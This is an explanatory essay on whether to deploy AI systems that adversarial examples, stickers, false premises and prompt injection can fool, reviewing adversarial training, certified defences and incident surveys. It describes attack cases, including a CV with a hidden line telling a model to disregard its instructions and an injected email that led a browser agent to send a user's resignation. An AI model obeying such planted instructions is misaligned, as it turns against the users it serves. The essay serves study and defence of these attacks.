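# Whether to deploy AI systems that simple input manipulations can fool

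## What does it mean to fool an AI system with a simple input?

An input manipulation is a change to what an AI system reads, sees or hears that makes the system give a wrong or unwanted output. The change can be tiny, such as faint noise over a photograph, or crude, such as a handwritten note stuck to an object. Systems that do well on ordinary inputs often fail on manipulated ones, and an ordinary accuracy test does little to reveal this. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues noted in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that an attacker can often reduce a system's accuracy to that of random guessing, even when the system is normally more accurate than people.

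Suppose a hospital or a shop has an AI system that does its job well, and someone then demonstrates an easy way to mislead it. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, whether or not it built it, has to decide what to do. It can release the system anyway and accept the risk. It can restrict the system, for instance to tasks where a wrong output does little harm, or to uses where a person checks each output. It can delay until a repair or a better test exists, or it can refuse to use the system for that purpose. The choice depends partly on the type of manipulation, because the types differ considerably in who can carry them out.

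### Four kinds of manipulation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misjudges it, though a person would judge it correctly. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a layer of noise to a photograph of a panda, having calculated the noise from the image classifier they were testing, GoogLeNet (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). No value in the picture changed by more than .007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet had correctly identified the panda in the original, but it confidently labelled the altered picture a gibbon, although a person could not tell the two versions apart (*AI is vulnerable to attack. Can it ever be used safely?*, Nature, 2024).

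Physical changes to an object can fool an AI system without any calculation. In 2021 OpenAI reported that photographs of handwritten words often fooled CLIP, its model for linking images with text, and that the trick required only pen and paper. The Decoder reported that CLIP identified an apple as an iPod when the apple had a note on it with the word "iPod". CLIP is now an old model, so the example illustrates this kind of manipulation but doesn't show how well current image recognition works.

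A third kind adds an irrelevant or false sentence to a question. Suppose a question says that a shopper buys twelve apples and eats three, and that four of the twelve are green, then asks how many are left. The colour doesn't affect the answer, so a model that also subtracts the four has been fooled by a detail that most schoolchildren would ignore. False sentences are more worrying. A user might wrongly say that two medicines are safe together and then ask about the dose, and the model might base its answer on the error.

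The fourth kind is prompt injection, security researchers' term since 2022 for text placed in material that a language model reads, which the model then follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One applicant hides a line in the file telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model does so. Unlike a false sentence, which gives the model bad information for the recruiter's task, an injected instruction gives it a different task.

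### Accidents and attacks

The same wrong outputs can occur when nobody is trying to fool the system. People mistype words, and microphones pick up background noise. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, mention stop signs that blow over in the wind and pedestrians who wear shirts with road signs printed on them. Such accidents are a reliability problem, and a deployer can estimate how often they happen by testing the system on a large sample of realistic inputs.

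Random testing is unreliable against an attacker, who searches for the rare input on which the system fails and can then reuse it at will. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a test of a million cases has just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Goodfellow and colleagues add that random errors in an image mostly cancel out inside the model, while an attacker can choose every error to push the model's output in the same direction. A system can therefore tolerate noise and typing errors well and still be easy to fool on purpose. However, a system that withstands a strong and determined attacker will probably withstand random errors too.

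The philosopher David Danks wrote in IEEE Spectrum that there is some basis for hoping the everyday world "will not conspire to deceive" a deployed system, because a successful attack takes careful work. But he thought this hope was almost certainly unwarranted in defence, where an opponent has the time and motive to do that work. The same system can therefore face mostly accidents in one setting and mostly attacks in another.

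### The formal definition, and what falls outside it

For changes like the one to the panda, researchers have a precise definition. Let x be an ordinary input, y its correct label and f(x) the model's output, and let D measure the distance between two inputs. A changed input x′ is an adversarial example if

D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y,

where ε (epsilon) is a small number that the researcher fixes in advance. For images a common choice of D is the largest change to any single pixel, so that ε caps how far each pixel may move. The definition assumes that a change this small cannot alter the true answer: a panda with slightly different pixels is still a panda.

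Robustness, in general, is how well a system keeps giving correct outputs when its inputs are manipulated. The definition turns it into something that researchers can measure, at least in principle. In the version that Carlini and colleagues set out, the tester finds, for each ordinary input, the permitted x′ on which the model does worst, and then averages the model's loss (its numerical penalty for being wrong) over all those worst cases:

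robustness = average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ with D(x, x′) < ε of L(f(x′), y) ].

A lower value is better. Finding the true maximum is usually impractical, so testers use the strongest attack they have instead. If that attack is weak, the model looks more robust than it is.

A simpler figure is the attack success rate, the share of manipulation attempts that succeed in a stated test. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits with ε = .25, and one of their networks misread 89.4% of them. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%, so trusting the model only when it was confident would not have helped. The test has to be stated because the rate would change with a different attack, ε or model.

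Stickers do not fit the definition well. A note stuck on an apple changes some pixels enormously, so a cap on the change to each pixel rules it out, even though no person would mistake the apple for anything else. Gilmer and colleagues also point out that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but counts as a large change under the usual distance measures.

The idea of staying close to an original input fits text even less well. Text changes by whole words, and the number of words changed is no guide to how much the meaning changed, since adding "not" can reverse a question and adding a paragraph of padding can leave it as it was. For prompt injection, the idea more or less stops applying. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position*, a paper on attacks against language models, that virtually any text an attacker controls can carry the attack, so researchers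 almost always leave the range of permitted inputs unbounded. Success can also be hard to define. Testers can check whether an assistant sent an unauthorised email, but whether a chatbot's answer was "harmful" is a judgement, which they often leave to another language model that also makes mistakes.

Researchers disagree about what a deployer can learn from a test limited to changes within ε. Carlini and colleagues concede that passing such a test does not make a system safe against realistic attackers, but they think a system that fails it would almost certainly fail against those attackers too. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make an undetectable change and found no compelling example. Both points can be true, because a failed test is good evidence that the model is brittle but poor evidence that anyone will exploit it in that particular way.

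### What the attacker knows and can change

An attacker model (security specialists also say "threat model") is the stated set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, can change and wants. Without one, a claim that a system is robust has no clear meaning. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to feed into the system, from the most constrained to the least:

| What the attacker may supply | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
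|---|---|
| A change that no person can detect | No compelling real case found |
| Any change that preserves the content | A pirate crops or re-films a pay-per-view boxing match so that copyright detection misses it |
| Anything that seems ordinary to a person nearby | An innocent-sounding advertisement gives a command to a voice assistant |
| Anything that carries a required payload | Spam that still delivers its advertisement; malware that still works |
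| Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The applicant with the doctored CV belongs in the third row, because a recruiter who opens the file should notice nothing odd. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can alter the video more than one might expect, because his viewers want him to succeed and will tolerate poor picture quality.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. With full knowledge ("white-box"), an attacker has the model and all its internal numbers. With minimal knowledge ("black-box"), an attacker can at most send inputs and look at the outputs, perhaps only a limited number of times. Slides by Vassilev, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), put a "gray-box" level of partial knowledge between the two. A shop whose chatbot runs on a supplier's closed model has reason not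 to assume that it faces only black-box attackers. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on secrecy about how a defence works, and an altered input that fools one model often fools another that somebody else trained separately, so an attacker can learn a good deal without touching the shop's system.

Some risk remains whatever the deployer assumes or safeguards it adds. David C thinks prompt injection will always be part of this residual risk for systems built on today's language models, because no product removes it entirely.

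### Why models are open to manipulation

Small changes to an input can fool a model partly because their effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues start from a simple model that multiplies each number in the input by a weight and sums the results. If the input has n numbers, the weights have an average size of m, and an attacker moves every number by ε in the least favourable direction, the total shifts by ε × m × n. With invented but plausible figures of 150,000 numbers in an image, an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the shift is 10.5, which could easily change the answer. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that modern neural networks behave enough like this simple model to share its weakness.

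The sum explains how tiny changes build up, but not why a model responds to such faint signals. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) looks for the reason in the data. Training rewards a classifier only for being right, so the classifier learns to use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns people cannot see. Many patterns are useful but not robust. In the paper's terms, a pattern is "useful" if it correlates with the correct label, and "robust" if that correlation survives the worst change the attacker is allowed to make.

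In one experiment, researchers altered ordinary pictures very slightly so that a standard classifier misidentified them, for example by classifying a dog as a cat. They then relabelled each picture to match the mistake. To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabelled, but a new classifier trained on it reached good accuracy on normal, unaltered pictures. The tiny alterations were the only dependable link between the training pictures and their labels, so they must have contained information that helps tell cats from dogs.

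Some researchers doubt that this explanation is complete. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these invisible patterns are useful in the full sense that natural ones are, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular trained model that do not depend on such patterns. Ilyas and colleagues had themselves allowed for other causes. The cause can matter to deployers, because retraining might remove a blind spot peculiar to one model, but a weakness that comes from the data may well recur if they switch to a rival product trained on similar data.

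Language models have the additional problem that they cannot keep instructions and data strictly apart. David C explains this by comparison with SQL injection, an older attack that slips commands into a form field meant only for data. Programmers can stop that attack because a database can separate the two. A language model receives the recruiter's instruction and the applicant's CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next from all of it. Developers can mark some passages as data and train the model to give them less weight, but this only makes the model less likely to follow a planted instruction.

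### Deployment with the flaw in place

At first, many researchers saw adversarial examples as a fault that developers had to fix before using AI systems in the real world. According to Nature, the standard worry was that a subtly altered stop sign could cause a crash. Rando and colleagues still consider robustness to small image changes, the "toy" version of the problem, largely unsolved. Developers deployed the systems anyway, partly because the attack seemed an odd choice for a real criminal. Nicholas Frosst, who had worked on adversarial examples at Google, told Nature that anyone who wants to confuse a driverless car can just take the sign down. *Ares* (2022), a paper on a testing framework, cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples but said the subject "looks futuristic" and had no tools to deal with it.

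According to Gilmer and colleagues, companies often install malware detectors on the assumption that a motivated attacker can fool them. The companies use the detectors to catch known malware from unsophisticated attackers, or to route suspicious files to the right human expert. The detectors are useful in these roles because nobody treats them as the last line of defence.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's March 2025 survey of the field, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe AI systems as widely deployed across national economies but still vulnerable to attacks that cause "spectacular failures". They make no recommendation on how much risk is acceptable because they consider it too dependent on the particular use. For language models, it is largely too late to delay deployment until such attacks can be prevented. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature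 of AI prompt injection* reports broad agreement among experts that only giving up language models altogether would prevent prompt injection, and adds that this is no longer really possible. David C writes that a task may not be a good one for a language model if the system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

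## Can the weakness be removed before release?

Developers can currently repair the weakness only partly. The repairs work better for image classifiers than for language models, and they usually make an image classifier somewhat worse at its ordinary job. If developers can remove the weakness completely, a worried deployer only has to wait. Otherwise, waiting achieves little, and the deployer must either accept some risk of manipulation or refuse to use the system for that task.

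### Training on the worst case

The standard repair for image classifiers is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on manipulated inputs so that it learns to withstand them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its usual form. For each batch of training images, the developer's program does the following:

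1. It moves each image to a random point within the permitted distance ε of the original.
2. It works out which way to shift each pixel to increase the model's loss, and shifts every pixel a small step that way. If a pixel has now moved further than ε, the program brings it back to the limit.
3. It repeats the second step several times, which gives an approximation of the worst permitted version of the image.
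4. It adjusts the model's weights so that the model does better on the altered image, still using the original label. The adjusted model has new weak points, so the search starts again with the next batch.

In symbols, with θ for the model's weights, the developer chooses θ to minimise

average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x′), y) ].

The part in square brackets is the same worst-case loss that testers use to measure robustness. The search for a bad input raises this loss and training lowers it, so researchers call this a min-max problem.

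If training brought this quantity close to zero, almost no permitted change could fool the model. But nobody can compute the true maximum for a large network. Mądry and colleagues argue that the step-by-step search gets close to it. For each of a handful of images, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around it and reached nearly the same loss every time. This is good evidence, although they accept that a much worse input could exist where this kind of search doesn't reach.

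Versions that used less computation did badly. When Mądry and colleagues replaced the repeated small steps with one large step, their networks learned to resist that attack but had no resistance to the full search, at least for larger values of ε. Small networks also did badly. Some gave the same answer for every image, although they could learn the task well from ordinary pictures.

The main test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. With ordinary training, the network correctly identified 95.2% of normal photographs. After adversarial training, it identified 87.3% of normal photographs and 45.8% of those altered by the strongest attack in the test. The 45.8% is low, but it would have been close to zero without adversarial training. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same group of attacks on every model, lists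 a comparable network with ordinary training at 94.78% on normal photographs and 0.00% under attack. Mądry and colleagues were hopeful in 2017 that robust models were within reach.

### What the repair costs

Defenses have improved since then, but slowly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with conventionally trained models. The table shows results for the most robust model on each of three collections of photographs. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range on the two CIFAR collections and up to 4/255 on ImageNet.

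| Collection | Best ordinary model, normal images | Most robust model, normal images | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 99.50% | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 96.08% | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 91.00% | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The best ordinary models often have a different design from the robust ones, so the table overstates how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy on normal images. When Bunzel compared ImageNet models of the same design, the robust ones were on average 8.52 percentage points less accurate. They rarely beat their ordinary counterparts, and never by more than 0.4 points. The gap has also narrowed, with the average accuracy of robust ImageNet models on normal images rising from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024.

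Bunzel complains that papers about robust models hardly ever mention this loss of accuracy. A company that reads about a robust model with 84% accuracy can't tell whether the defence lowered accuracy by 2 points, which might be acceptable for the added protection, or by 10, which might make the model useless as a product. The defence reduces accuracy in ordinary use and helps only during an attack, so whether it is worthwhile depends heavily on how often attacks happen.

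Training a model to resist manipulated inputs also takes more computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the computation for a training step at nine times the usual amount when the search for an input that fools the model takes ten steps. Their best CIFAR-10 model needed 300 million computer-generated pictures and reached 74% accuracy under attack.

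Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether more computing power could solve the problem. They trained models of many sizes on different amounts of data and projected from the results that accuracy under attack would rise slowly, then level off near 90%. Matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. These projections assume that training methods stay the same, and the researchers see more hope in better methods than in more hardware.

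In a small trial, Bartoldson and colleagues showed volunteers the altered pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated from the answers that people would get only about 90% right on the whole test. In the remaining cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. Faults in the test therefore explain part of the gap between current models and a perfect score, but not the gap between the models' roughly 75% and people's 90%. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard gives no sign that anyone is closing that gap quickly.

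A good score against one kind of manipulation, such as faint noise, is also weak evidence that a system will resist another, such as stickers. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that adversarial training protects mainly against the types of attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits did keep much of its accuracy when they measured the size of the change in a different way, but its accuracy fell sharply once the attacker went slightly beyond the ε used in training. More recently, *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models against changes measured in three different ways and found worst-case failures that a test with one measure misses.

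### Defences that come with a proof

Testing can only show that the attacks tried so far have failed. A certified defence offers a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the system's answer. The best-known method for large image classifiers is randomised smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019.

The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each one, and runs the classifier on all of them. The most common label becomes the answer. A small change to the original image barely alters the overall collection of noisy copies, so it can't change many of the labels or overturn one that wins by a wide margin.

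The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability at least pA, and gives any other label with probability at most pB. The answer then stays the same for every change smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −1.28. This gives R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

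A radius of 0.64 is smaller than it sounds. It is the straight-line distance between two images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every number in the image, with each number running from 0 to 1. An image might contain 150,000 numbers. Changing each of them by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, gives a distance of about 1.52, so this certificate would not cover a change about as faint as the one that caused the panda to be classified as a gibbon.

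The changes a sticker makes are far outside the certified radius. If a sticker covers 1% of the same image and changes each of the 1,500 numbers it covers by 0.5, the distance is about 19, or thirty times the radius. Adding more noise would increase σ, but it would also hide detail from the classifier, so pA falls and ordinary accuracy tends to fall too. The system also has to run the classifier many times for each image, often thousands of times to issue a certificate, which may be too slow for a moving car. The certificate guarantees only that the answer won't change, so it can apply to a wrong answer as well as a right one.

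The guarantee doesn't apply directly to text, because text changes by whole words and not by small measurable amounts. A developer could count changed words instead, but a guarantee that covers five swapped words would not protect against an attacker who adds a paragraph.

### Do accuracy and stability conflict?

Adversarial training might reduce accuracy only because researchers haven't yet found the right method. If so, deployers who wait could hope for a system that is both robust and accurate. But some theorists think the conflict between robustness and accuracy is more fundamental. Tsipras and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that it is unavoidable for one artificial task.

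In this task, every input contains one strong clue to its class, which is right, say, 95% of the time, and many weak clues that are each barely better than a guess. Together, the weak clues are almost always right, so a classifier that uses them can be more than 99% accurate. But the weak clues are so faint that an attacker can reverse all of them at once by changing each one slightly. The altered input then looks like a genuine member of the other class whose strong clue happens to be wrong. A very accurate classifier gets those genuine cases right, so it has to get the altered input wrong.

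If the strong clue is right with probability p and the classifier's ordinary error rate is δ, its accuracy under attack is at most δ × p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95 and an error rate of 1%, that limit is 19%. A classifier that ignores the weak clues is 95% accurate whether or not it is attacked. Whatever the training method, the developer has to choose between these two outcomes.

The weak clues resemble the useful but fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues later found in real photographs. But the proof depends on how reliable the strong clue is. If it were right 99.9% of the time, the formula would put no limit on a classifier with a 1% error rate. Nobody has shown that the strong clues in road signs or X-rays are as unreliable as the proof requires.

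Other results rely on geometry. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, give a simple example in which the inputs are random points on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. Points in the northern half belong to one class and points in the southern half to the other. In high dimensions, unlike in three, nearly all points are close to the equator, because the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is usually tiny. The share of points at least 1/n^(1/4) from the equator is at most 1/√n. For n = 150,000, at least 99.7% of points lie within about 0.05 of the equator, so even a perfect classifier would be easy to fool, because a small push moves these points into the other class.

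This result assumes that inputs are spread evenly over the sphere, but photographs aren't spread evenly over all possible arrangements of pixels, most of which look like static. *Can We Rely on AI?* (Higham, 2023) points out that natural images may occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, and that developers could try to escape such results by measuring this smaller number and reducing it further. The difference could be large. With 50 dimensions, the same calculation shows only that about 86% of points lie within 0.38 of the equator.

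Another result in the survey is that, for any fixed number of layers and layer sizes, there is some dataset with well-separated classes on which every accurate network of that size is vulnerable to small changes to the input. A larger network can be both accurate and stable on the same data. However, the data in this result is chosen to be difficult for networks of a given size, and a deployer's data may be nothing like it.

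Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the proofs and practical computing, but they think the theory plausibly explains why real classifiers are so easy to fool. People recognise objects accurately and are rarely misled by changes this small, which is another reason for caution about applying the proofs to photographs. The theory alone is therefore a weak reason to refuse image systems permanently, though slow progress on RobustBench is a better reason not to expect a repair soon.

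### Why prompt injection is harder to repair

Prompt injection has no natural ε, or limit on how much the input can change, because the attacker can write almost anything. Adversarial training therefore has no complete set of permitted changes to search, and a certificate has no obvious radius. David C of the NCSC thinks the problem is more basic. Programmers fixed SQL injection by having the database keep instructions separate from data, and he argues that a language model can't do this.

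The remedy for SQL injection is a parameterised query. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database puts the text in the blank and never treats it as a command. This removes the cause of the problem, so the programmer doesn't have to predict what attackers will type.

A language model has no equivalent of the blank. David C therefore argues that detecting injection attempts, marking data and training the model to give genuine instructions priority are all attempts to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that doesn't have one. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

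David C prefers to think of a language model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its access. Programmers can normally repair a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He thinks developers should concentrate on making attacks less likely and less damaging, and accept that language models may be unsuitable for some uses.

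His argument rests on how today's models work, and he offers no proof that it must always hold. He writes that prompt injection "may never" be fully fixed. A new kind of model might keep instructions and data apart, but a deployer who waits for one is relying on a change in the basic technology, which is much less certain than a better version of the current product.

Defences for current models have a poor record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) reports that testers defeated twelve published defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

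Two weeks after David C's post, OpenAI published much the same view about its own product, Atlas, a web browser with an AI agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The admission carries some weight because OpenAI sells the agent and has good commercial reasons to say the opposite.

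### Is a lower success rate enough?

OpenAI argues that developers can keep making attacks harder and more expensive until the risk is acceptable, much as people still use email despite scams. It didn't conclude that it should withdraw the agent.

OpenAI uses a form of adversarial training. It trained a language model to act as an attacker, rewarding it when an attack succeeded. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the browser agent would respond, including the agent's private reasoning. The attacker then revises the injection and tries again. In one successful attack, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on attacks like this and then looks for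 more.

OpenAI has an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's reasoning and may have much less computing power. It can also find some attacks before criminals do. But it published no attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't judge how much safer the agent became. The search also covers only the attacks that OpenAI's own attacker finds, which is a much weaker basis for confidence than a search within a fixed ε.

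The benefit of a lower attack success rate depends on how often the attacker can try. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. After 100 attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one has worked. If the developer cuts the rate to 0.1%, that chance falls to about 10%, which could easily make an unacceptable product acceptable. But an attacker who can send 10,000 emails at almost no cost is still almost certain to succeed at least once. Real attempts also aren't independent, since an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it until someone notices.

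Lower rates therefore help most when failed attempts have consequences for the attacker. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so a deployer who keeps good logs may spot the early failures and respond in time.

Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the firm Aikido Security, told Fortune that this sort of testing can catch obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying problem (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). He wants much clearer limits on what these systems may do and whose instructions they should follow. Until those limits exist, he doubts the trade-off makes sense for everyday users.

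Eriksen and OpenAI disagree more about how much risk is tolerable in a browser that can reach a person's accounts than about the technology. A deployer who can tolerate occasional failures may benefit a good deal from waiting for a version that is harder to fool, but waiting helps much less when even one successful injection is unacceptable.

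## How often do such tricks cause harm in real use?

Documented cases of serious harm from manipulated inputs are few, and most of the manipulation recorded in real use is crude fraud, spam and phishing. It is unclear how much of this is due to a low rate of harm and how much to poor records. A laboratory attack success rate doesn't settle the matter, because the amount of harm also depends on how many people try and on what happens once they have fooled the system:

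harmful events = attempts × share that succeed × share of successes that lead to harm.

Laboratory tests measure only how often attacks succeed. Even if nearly every attack can fool a system, such attacks do no harm if nobody tries them or if someone catches the errors in time.

### Eight well-known cases

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, examined how real some well-known "real-world" attacks on machine learning were. They took most of their cases from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the American non-profit MITRE. They dropped cases that had no detailed account elsewhere and cases that relied on human effort alone, such as Twitter users teaching Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. They added some prominent papers that claimed to demonstrate practical attacks, for a total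 of eight cases.

For Raff and colleagues, a real-world attack is one that happens outside academia, with malicious intent, to an organisation that doesn't want it. They give six reasons for doubting that a case shows much real risk:

- The attacker had an easier way to achieve the same thing.
- The attack would not give a real attacker what he wants.
- The defender could largely have prevented it with ordinary measures outside machine learning.
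- Researchers tested it only on prepared data, without the rest of the system around the model.
- Researchers attacked a real or realistic system without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to.
- An outsider reported the weakness to the company, which fixed it or reduced the risk. A criminal could have used it, but nobody has confirmed that one did.

| Case | Manipulated input? | Reasons for doubt |
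|---|---|---|
| Malware disguised to pass Cylance's antivirus product | Yes | Reported to the company, no confirmed misuse |
| Copying a translation model by collecting its answers | No | Little to gain, prepared data, no malice |
| Leak of a face-recognition service's data and code | No | Reported to the company, no confirmed misuse |
| Printed patch on a hat to defeat face recognition | Yes | Easier alternative, little to gain, prepared data |
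| Emails built to pass Proofpoint's spam filter | Yes | Little to gain, reported to the company |
| Deepfaked faces used to defraud a Chinese tax office | Yes | Ordinary measures would have helped |
| Bing's alleged copying of Google's search results | No | None |
| Sound played to fool a speaker-recognition system | Yes | Little to gain, ordinary measures, prepared data |

Only five of the eight cases involve a manipulated input, and criminals demonstrably profited in only one of those five, the tax-office fraud, where they took about $77 million. Raff and colleagues raise only one doubt about this case, that better identity checks could have stopped it. That is a good reason to improve the checks, but the loss still occurred. The survey is therefore better evidence about what companies should spend money on than about how often harm occurs.

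Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies have no immediate need for robust models, because other changes to the system reduce the risk more cheaply. They make exceptions for governments, banks and firms whose models go into other companies' products. They think robust models are most useful when attackers can study the model itself, because someone has stolen it or the company ships it to customers. They expect the risk to grow because, if companies improve only their ordinary security, adversarial attack "will eventually become the lowest-effort attack vector".

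The survey's preprint dates from June 2023, before AI agents were widely used, and the version published in 2025 at AIES, a conference on AI and ethics, still includes no cases of prompt injection. It therefore provides little evidence about systems that read emails from strangers and act on them.

### Crude tricks against real detectors

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They found no real incident caused by an adversarial example.

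One security company uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate well-known brands to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, its detector was unsure about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts had to sort. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. When researchers examined a small number of the others, they found tricks that had been known for decades.

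In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries to it as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that practitioners have given defences against adversarial examples low priority because real attackers use simple tactics. This is reassuring for a deployer worried mainly about faint, carefully calculated noise, but much less so for one worried about simple manipulation, since simple tactics are what got past the detector. The researchers are cautious even about calculated attacks. In their slides, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

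An attack that fools a model may still fail against the whole system. Facebook's spam detection, another case study, has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, and a spammer has to get past all of them. The verdict also isn't instant, which makes it harder for the spammer to learn from each attempt. An attack's success rate against a model alone can therefore overstate the danger.

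An attack that gets past a detector sometimes still has to fool a person before it causes harm. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed 126 people screenshots that included real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Most people easily recognised the badly made pages, but some of the well-made ones deceived most participants, including IT experts. Nobody in the study could lose a password or any money, so it doesn't give a rate of actual harm, but it does show that counting fooled detectors would be a poor way to estimate the number of victims.

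### What practitioners have seen

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who work with AI. Twenty-four of them, or 17.3%, had experienced what the questionnaire called a circumvention of an AI system or workflow. That sounds like a lot, but their descriptions suggest a much lower figure for attacks on the models themselves:

- Five people (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning.
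- Six described data breaches, which probably had nothing to do with a model's weaknesses.
- Four described other security problems, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.
- Nine left the description blank or wrote something too vague to classify.

Three of the five attacks on machine learning involved inputs to a working model, and the other two involved training data. In one of the three, job applicants spammed a recruitment system. The other two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents who reported them doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The survey therefore contains one clear case of deliberate input manipulation among 139 people. If all nine unclear replies were attacks on machine learning, the total would rise from five to 14, or about 10% of respondents.

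Some respondents may not have thought of everyday evasion as an attack on AI. One described users who tried out different comments to see what would trigger the company's spam and abuse filters, then shared their findings with others. This respondent mentioned it only later, when asked about a different kind of attack.

The sample is also a poor basis for estimating how often working systems are attacked. Grosse and colleagues recruited volunteers through their own contacts and online communities. About 17% of respondents worked for organisations that were only starting to develop models, and another 23% for organisations still getting them into production, so many of the organisations had little for an attacker to target.

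Respondents who dismissed the threat of manipulated inputs most often said that outsiders couldn't reach the data. Others said that the attack didn't fit their use of AI or that nobody would bother. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) gives some support to this view. It suggests that concern may be low because companies give outsiders little access to their models, which leaves attackers few opportunities. This is plausible for a camera that inspects parts inside a factory, but not for an assistant that reads incoming email, because anyone can send it a message.

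### Instructions planted on web pages

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2–3 billion public web pages, mostly from the English-speaking web. Google first searched for common phrases such as "if you are an AI", but most matches came from research papers and articles about prompt injection. So its Gemini model then judged the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it looked out of place, and people checked the results.

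The genuine attempts had very different purposes:

- Pranks told AI assistants to do something silly, such as change their tone.
- Some site owners wanted AI summaries of their pages to include useful context.
- Businesses tried to make assistants recommend them over their competitors.
- Some sites told AI agents to stay away, and one tried to trap them on a page that never finished loading.
- A small number of instructions aimed to steal data.
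- Others would have deleted all the files on the user's computer.

Google counted only the attempts at theft and destruction as malicious. These attempts were mostly crude, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google found no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. It also thought the file-deleting commands were unlikely to work.

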